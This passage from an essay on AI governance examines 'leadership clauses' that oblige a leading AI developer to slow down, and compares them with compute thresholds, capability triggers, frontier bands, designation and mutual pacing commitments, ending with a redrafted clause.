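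That temptation is weaker for a company that can resume work after stopping, as AI developers can. But the leadership clause gives a developer a further reason to wait, because its rival's continued progress releases it from the duty. Each developer can truthfully say that it would slow down if the other were further behind.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief, declaring in October 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that same month made his claims easier to believe.

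According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, better intelligence had shown that the estimates were wrong. The United States, which was supposed to be behind, had about 40 missiles, and the Soviet Union had four.

Under a leadership clause, the United States would have had no duty to slow down for most of that time, because nearly everything its officials believed implied that it was not ahead. The Air Force was also a poor judge of who was ahead, because it operated the country's long-range missiles and stood to gain from a high estimate of the enemy's. An AI developer under a leadership clause similarly gains from a high estimate of its rivals.

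Khrushchev seems to have hoped that the United States would give in if it thought it was far behind, as followers do in some patent races, but the United States built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about how many missiles the Soviets really had might have prevented the race. That may be too hopeful, because the United States knew the truth by 1961, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Correcting a mistake about who leads does not by itself slow the leader, but it would have made it harder for a leader with a duty to delay to deny that duty.

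The comparison with AI has limits. Missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities. A government could photograph launch sites from space, but a satellite image of a data center doesn't show which model is running inside. Officials also had several years to correct their estimates, much longer than a lead in AI is likely to last.

### Is it safer for a careful developer to lead?

A developer that believes its leadership makes AI safer has another reason to resist a delay. Amodei's case for leading is that the Race to the Top works best from the front. As an example, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for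 its mission.

Amodei accepts that leading also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are too weak for their adoption by other developers to make up for that. Amodei also grants that a company can raise standards without being first, so Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could do so while in second place or tied for first.

Mowshowitz also worries, though less, that someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in. Other companies would then hear that a practice matters more to recruits than it does. He thinks the result is usually good, but the desire to fit in makes recruits' statements weaker evidence of what draws people to the company.

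The models help separate two kinds of harm a leader can do. If risk depends on the frontier, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a developer that is two months ahead directly moves the frontier forward by at most two months compared with a world in which its rivals set the pace. The indirect effect is not limited by the size of the lead, because a leader can also make every rival move faster by proving that something is possible or by frightening their investors.

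The benefit of leading is harder to estimate. Amodei describes how influence works but does not show how much more of it a company gains by being two months ahead instead of level. If most of the influence comes from having good models and a good reputation, Anthropic could use nearly all of a lead for safety work and lose little influence. If it comes mainly from being first, even a short delay could lose the company much of it, though a leadership clause would end the delay before the company lost its place. Either way, the argument for leading justifies keeping some margin over rivals, but not refusing to use the rest of the lead for safety.

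## Conditions that depend less on who leads

A leadership clause requires an estimate of how soon every rival will catch up, and most of the evidence is held by companies that have no reason to share it. Other conditions could impose the same duty to delay while relying on evidence that is easier to get. The table compares what someone has to verify under each condition and who could do it.

| Condition | What someone must verify | Who could do it |
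|---|---|---|
| Leadership clause | How soon every rival will catch up | Nobody at present |
| Fixed threshold | A developer's training computation and revenue | Auditors and a regulator |
| Capability trigger | What one developer's models can do | An evaluator inside that developer |
| Frontier band | Whether a developer is roughly within reach of the best | An evaluator with access to several developers |
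| Designation | Whether a developer meets published criteria, and any rebuttal | A regulator, then the courts |
| Mutual commitment | Whether the named rivals have signed, then whether they comply | Anyone for the signatures, inspectors for compliance |

### Fixed thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 is already in force, and the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws mainly require developers to publish and report, but a legislature could use the same thresholds for a duty to delay.

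A regulator can apply these thresholds without knowing anything about a developer's rivals. The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer separates the leading companies from one another. If OpenAI had put a fifth of its December 2025 chips into one training run, at 30% of peak speed, it would have passed that threshold in under six days.

A developer cannot avoid SB 53 by splitting a training run into stages, because the law also counts the computation used in later training. Distillation might work, because a developer that trains a small model on a larger model's answers can copy much of its ability with far less computation. The revenue test leaves a bigger gap, since a laboratory that sells nothing could overtake every other developer without ever facing the heaviest duties. A start-up with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not face them until January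 2028. Smaller firms that pass the computing threshold have lighter duties, but they must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents.

These thresholds may spread. According to the Institute for Security + Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June that would codify the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer describes the three states' laws as progress toward a common baseline (Lehane, 2026).

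### Duties triggered by a capability

In September, Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Such rules impose a duty on any developer whose models reach a set capability level, whether or not it is ahead. The early versions of Anthropic's policy also tied duties to capability levels.

Suppose developer A crosses the threshold in January and developer B in March, and each must pause for four months to make its model safe. A resumes in May and B in July, so both do the safety work and A keeps its two-month lead. A leadership clause that counted only leads of more than two months would require no delay from either. But A keeps its lead only if the rule also covers B. If B is abroad, or the rule is just A's own policy, the collective-action problem returns.

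A developer could avoid the trigger by testing halfheartedly or by stopping just short of the threshold. It could also divide the capability among several models, so that one designs experiments, another runs them and a third interprets the results. None would pass a test of automated research alone, but together they might do all of it, so the test should cover whatever combination of models the company uses. For small firms, the main expense would be proving that they are below the threshold, and a rule could spare them that expense by requiring tests only above a certain amount of computation.

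### A frontier band

A frontier band would bind every developer within, say, 12 months of the best one. A regulator would still have to compare developers, but a rough comparison would usually be enough. If an outsider estimates that B is three months behind A, with the 5.7-month margin of error from the earlier example, B could be anywhere from almost nine months behind to almost three months ahead. That range is too wide to show who leads, but both developers would be bound anywhere within it.

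If commitments bind every developer within 12 months of the leader, uncertainty matters at the far edge of that band. A developer that seems to be 11 months behind might be 16 months behind, and the regulator could bind it by mistake. That error probably matters less than one about the most capable developer. A 12-month band is also harder to evade than a leadership clause. The leader can escape a leadership clause by looking level with a rival, but to escape the band it has to look a year behind, and its products would show otherwise unless it stopped selling the good ones.

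If commitments bind every developer within 12 months of the leader, a developer that takes the lead from inside that band is already bound. The design fails if one developer pulls far ahead. Once developer A leads by 13 months, all the others fall outside the band, and only A is bound while they catch up. A rule that keeps developers bound for a fixed period after they enter the band could prevent this. Most small firms would be outside the band, except those that improve an open-weight model already close to the frontier, so this design too would need to exempt developers that use less than a minimum amount of computation.

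### Designation, with a right to rebut

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the most important online platforms. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. The company must notify the European Commission, which designates it unless the company can rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds. Several companies can be gatekeepers at once, so nobody has to rank them.

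The Commission has used both kinds of discretion. In February 2024, Apple persuaded it not to designate iMessage. Two months later, the Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system, although it had too few users to meet the thresholds. ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to the established platforms, and a fast-rising AI developer might make a similar argument. The EU's General Court rejected ByteDance's argument in July 2024, partly because TikTok had grown so quickly.

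The procedure would be too slow for AI. A company has two months to notify the Commission, the Commission then has 45 working days to decide, and the company has six more months to comply. That is about ten months, longer than most of the leads at issue, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could use all the time allowed. The user and turnover thresholds also depend on figures from the past three years. An AI version would need deadlines set in days, and the duty would have to stay in force during any dispute, as it does under the EU AI Act. This version would put almost no burden on small firms unless the regulator singled them out.

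### Commitments that start together

Developers could also promise to slow down once all their named rivals promise the same. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to Scientific American, the company cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said the leading developers would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic's delays in November are some evidence against that view, though a condition that every rival must meet is easy to propose if you expect it to fail.

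The starting condition is the easiest to check because anyone can see who has signed. Compliance is much harder to check and requires the inspections described earlier. Refusing to sign is the simplest way for a developer to avoid the duty, and it also releases everyone else. For example, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it, and the holdouts still block it.

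The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a less demanding condition for taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. An AI agreement could take effect once its signatories held 80% of the computing power of the five largest American developers. On Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have been the only developers that could individually block it by staying out.

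Another weakness of an agreement between named developers is that it doesn't bind newcomers. The missile treaty that Anthropic cited bound the United States and the Soviet Union, but not China. Small firms are unaffected until they are added to the agreement, and a developer that overtakes the signatories without having signed is free to continue. The agreement therefore needs rules for adding parties and for what happens if one refuses to join.

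*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same collective-action problem as Anthropic's policy. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, but signing does not commit their employers to anything. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

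### The pacing proposals of 2026

The letter did not choose a method. Several people have since proposed one, and none of their proposals depends on identifying a leader.

Amodei set out five principles for a federal law on November 30. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block both releases and internal use. Training or deployment would stop at capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It would therefore combine a frontier band with capability triggers.

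The remaining principle is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. To enforce it, an evaluator would have to know when the company finished the model, whether it was "significantly" better than the last one, and what staff were using it for. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. It could also describe capability research as safety research if the law exempted safety work, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does.

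Lifland welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would gain little time. Even if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, he and his colleagues expect it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's model is even roughly right, the initial waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time.

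Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and published its own options in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four, which they would mostly introduce in order of difficulty:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
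2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, so auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety.
3. A limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. They suggest choosing either this or the minimum shares.
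4. A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate. Their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company.

They regard the fourth as ideal in the long run but the hardest to carry out well. Their example is less strict than it sounds, since a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 4% on other research cuts the capability share to 19%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider a year too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to negotiate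 something more durable.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would require comparing AI with humans instead of comparing companies, and it could still bind a developer whatever progress its rivals made. But OpenAI also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so its starting point is more compatible with racing than the AI Futures Project's.

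| Proposal | Whom it binds | Main thing to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Companies at or near the frontier | Completion dates and how staff use each model |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Companies at or near the frontier | Capabilities and matching safeguards |
| OpenAI's principles | Every developer that adopts the shared standards | AI capability relative to people's |
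| AI Futures Project, shares of computing power | US frontier companies | What each company's chips are doing |
| AI Futures Project, age limit for research models | US frontier companies | Completion dates and how staff use each model |
| AI Futures Project, maximum risk | US frontier companies | Outside assessors' estimates of risk |

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is sympathetic to pacing but thinks practical constraints make most versions almost unworkable today. He sorts these versions into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety gates that a developer must pass before continuing, and speed limits on progress itself. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also "seem fairly easy to game". For example, a company could comply with a cap and still speed up by finding more efficient methods. The AI Futures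 Project partly anticipates this by proposing to measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress stays too fast.

Lifland argues that safety gates have a different weakness, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgments. He therefore prefers caps on computing power for now, though he would rather have the government make those judgments than the companies. Leicht also doubts that periodic reports can keep up, since a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. He adds that even embedded evaluators might not follow what is happening if AI systems quickly build their own successors. He would combine all three types in sequence. If nobody works out the details in time, he expects frightened politicians to turn to blunt measures, such as shutting down a company or devoting all computing power to customers. The AI Futures Project suggests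 the second measure as a way to enforce a temporary pause.

### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Critics object that the companies already in front would write these rules and benefit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that outside monitors modeled on bank supervisors will achieve little unless the government backs them with serious penalties.

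Compliance also takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue pace. A percentage cap would preserve the largest developers' advantage in chips, and an equal waiting period would preserve the leader's lead in months. A start-up with no customers could not spend 70% of its computing power on serving them.

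Drafters can fix most of this. Every design above can exempt small firms, and a cap could allow each company the same amount of computing power instead of the same percentage. A 15% cap would have left OpenAI with about 261,000 H100-equivalents for capability research at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI with 92,000. An equal cap of 100,000 would have brought the two companies almost level. Amodei also answers part of Karpf's complaint in his November essay, which proposes giving the government power to block models. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and says, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

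The objection remains strong against a rule that requires every developer to produce an expensive safety argument, however small its models. Exemptions also carry risk, because a small firm with a highly capable model can be as dangerous as a large one. This is a reason to base exemptions on computation and capability rather than revenue.

### A better clause for the leader

A developer that still prefers a leader-only duty can make that duty much easier to apply. The clause below builds on the earlier template for checking for close rivals, and deals mainly with how the duty starts, ends and is announced.

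With a single threshold at four months, a developer whose true lead is exactly four months would gain or lose the duty five or six times a year, because each monthly estimate is as likely to fall above the line as below it. The redraft therefore starts the duty at four months and ends it only below two. If estimates have a standard error of three months, a single estimate would still fall below two months, and wrongly end the duty, about 25% of the time when the true lead is four months. Requiring two such estimates in a row reduces that to about 6%, provided that their errors are independent.

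A minimum duration for the pause also helps, but it should not use up more of the lead than the developer can spare. A leader that starts four months ahead and pauses for 60 days still has about two months left if its rivals advance as expected. If they advance twice as fast, it has no lead left, so the duty to pause has to end early when a rival demonstrates that it has caught up.

The clause treats the developer as the leader unless an outside panel is at least 75% confident that a rival is close. This threshold implies that wrongly failing to delay is about three times as bad as wrongly delaying. The clause also excludes any rival that has accepted the same duty and is complying with it, so that two close developers can't excuse each other. Developers could adopt the clause one at a time, and each adoption would make it more like a mutual commitment.

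> If the developer or [a named outside panel] finds that the developer has crossed the automated-research threshold, the developer will stop training more capable models and stop using its most capable ones to improve later ones. It may resume once the panel accepts a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The panel will presume that the developer leads by at least four months. Within 30 days of the finding, the panel may set this presumption aside if it is at least 75% confident that a rival has crossed the same threshold, or will do so within four months, judged by the same standard. Missing evidence about a rival is not a reason to set the presumption aside, and the panel will review any decision to set it aside every 30 days. If the presumption stands, the duty to stop lasts at least 60 days from the finding. After that, it ends if two monthly determinations in a row put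 the lead below two months. It ends at any time if a rival publicly demonstrates that it has crossed the threshold. A developer that has accepted an equivalent duty and is complying with it does not count as a rival. The panel will publish each determination on its due date, with the estimated lead in months and its reasons, and may withhold only details that would help others build such a model. Panel members may have no financial interest in any AI developer. The developer may not dismiss or overrule them, and may weaken this clause only after six months' public notice.

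Under this clause, Anthropic's duty to delay would have begun on November 10, 2026, and the panel would have had to rule by December 10. In the worked case, the estimated chance that some rival was within six months was roughly 55% to 85%, and the chance that one was within four months would be lower. A panel with only public evidence would probably have left the duty in force. Anthropic would then have had a strong reason to seek evidence from OpenAI and Google, or to persuade them to accept the same clause.
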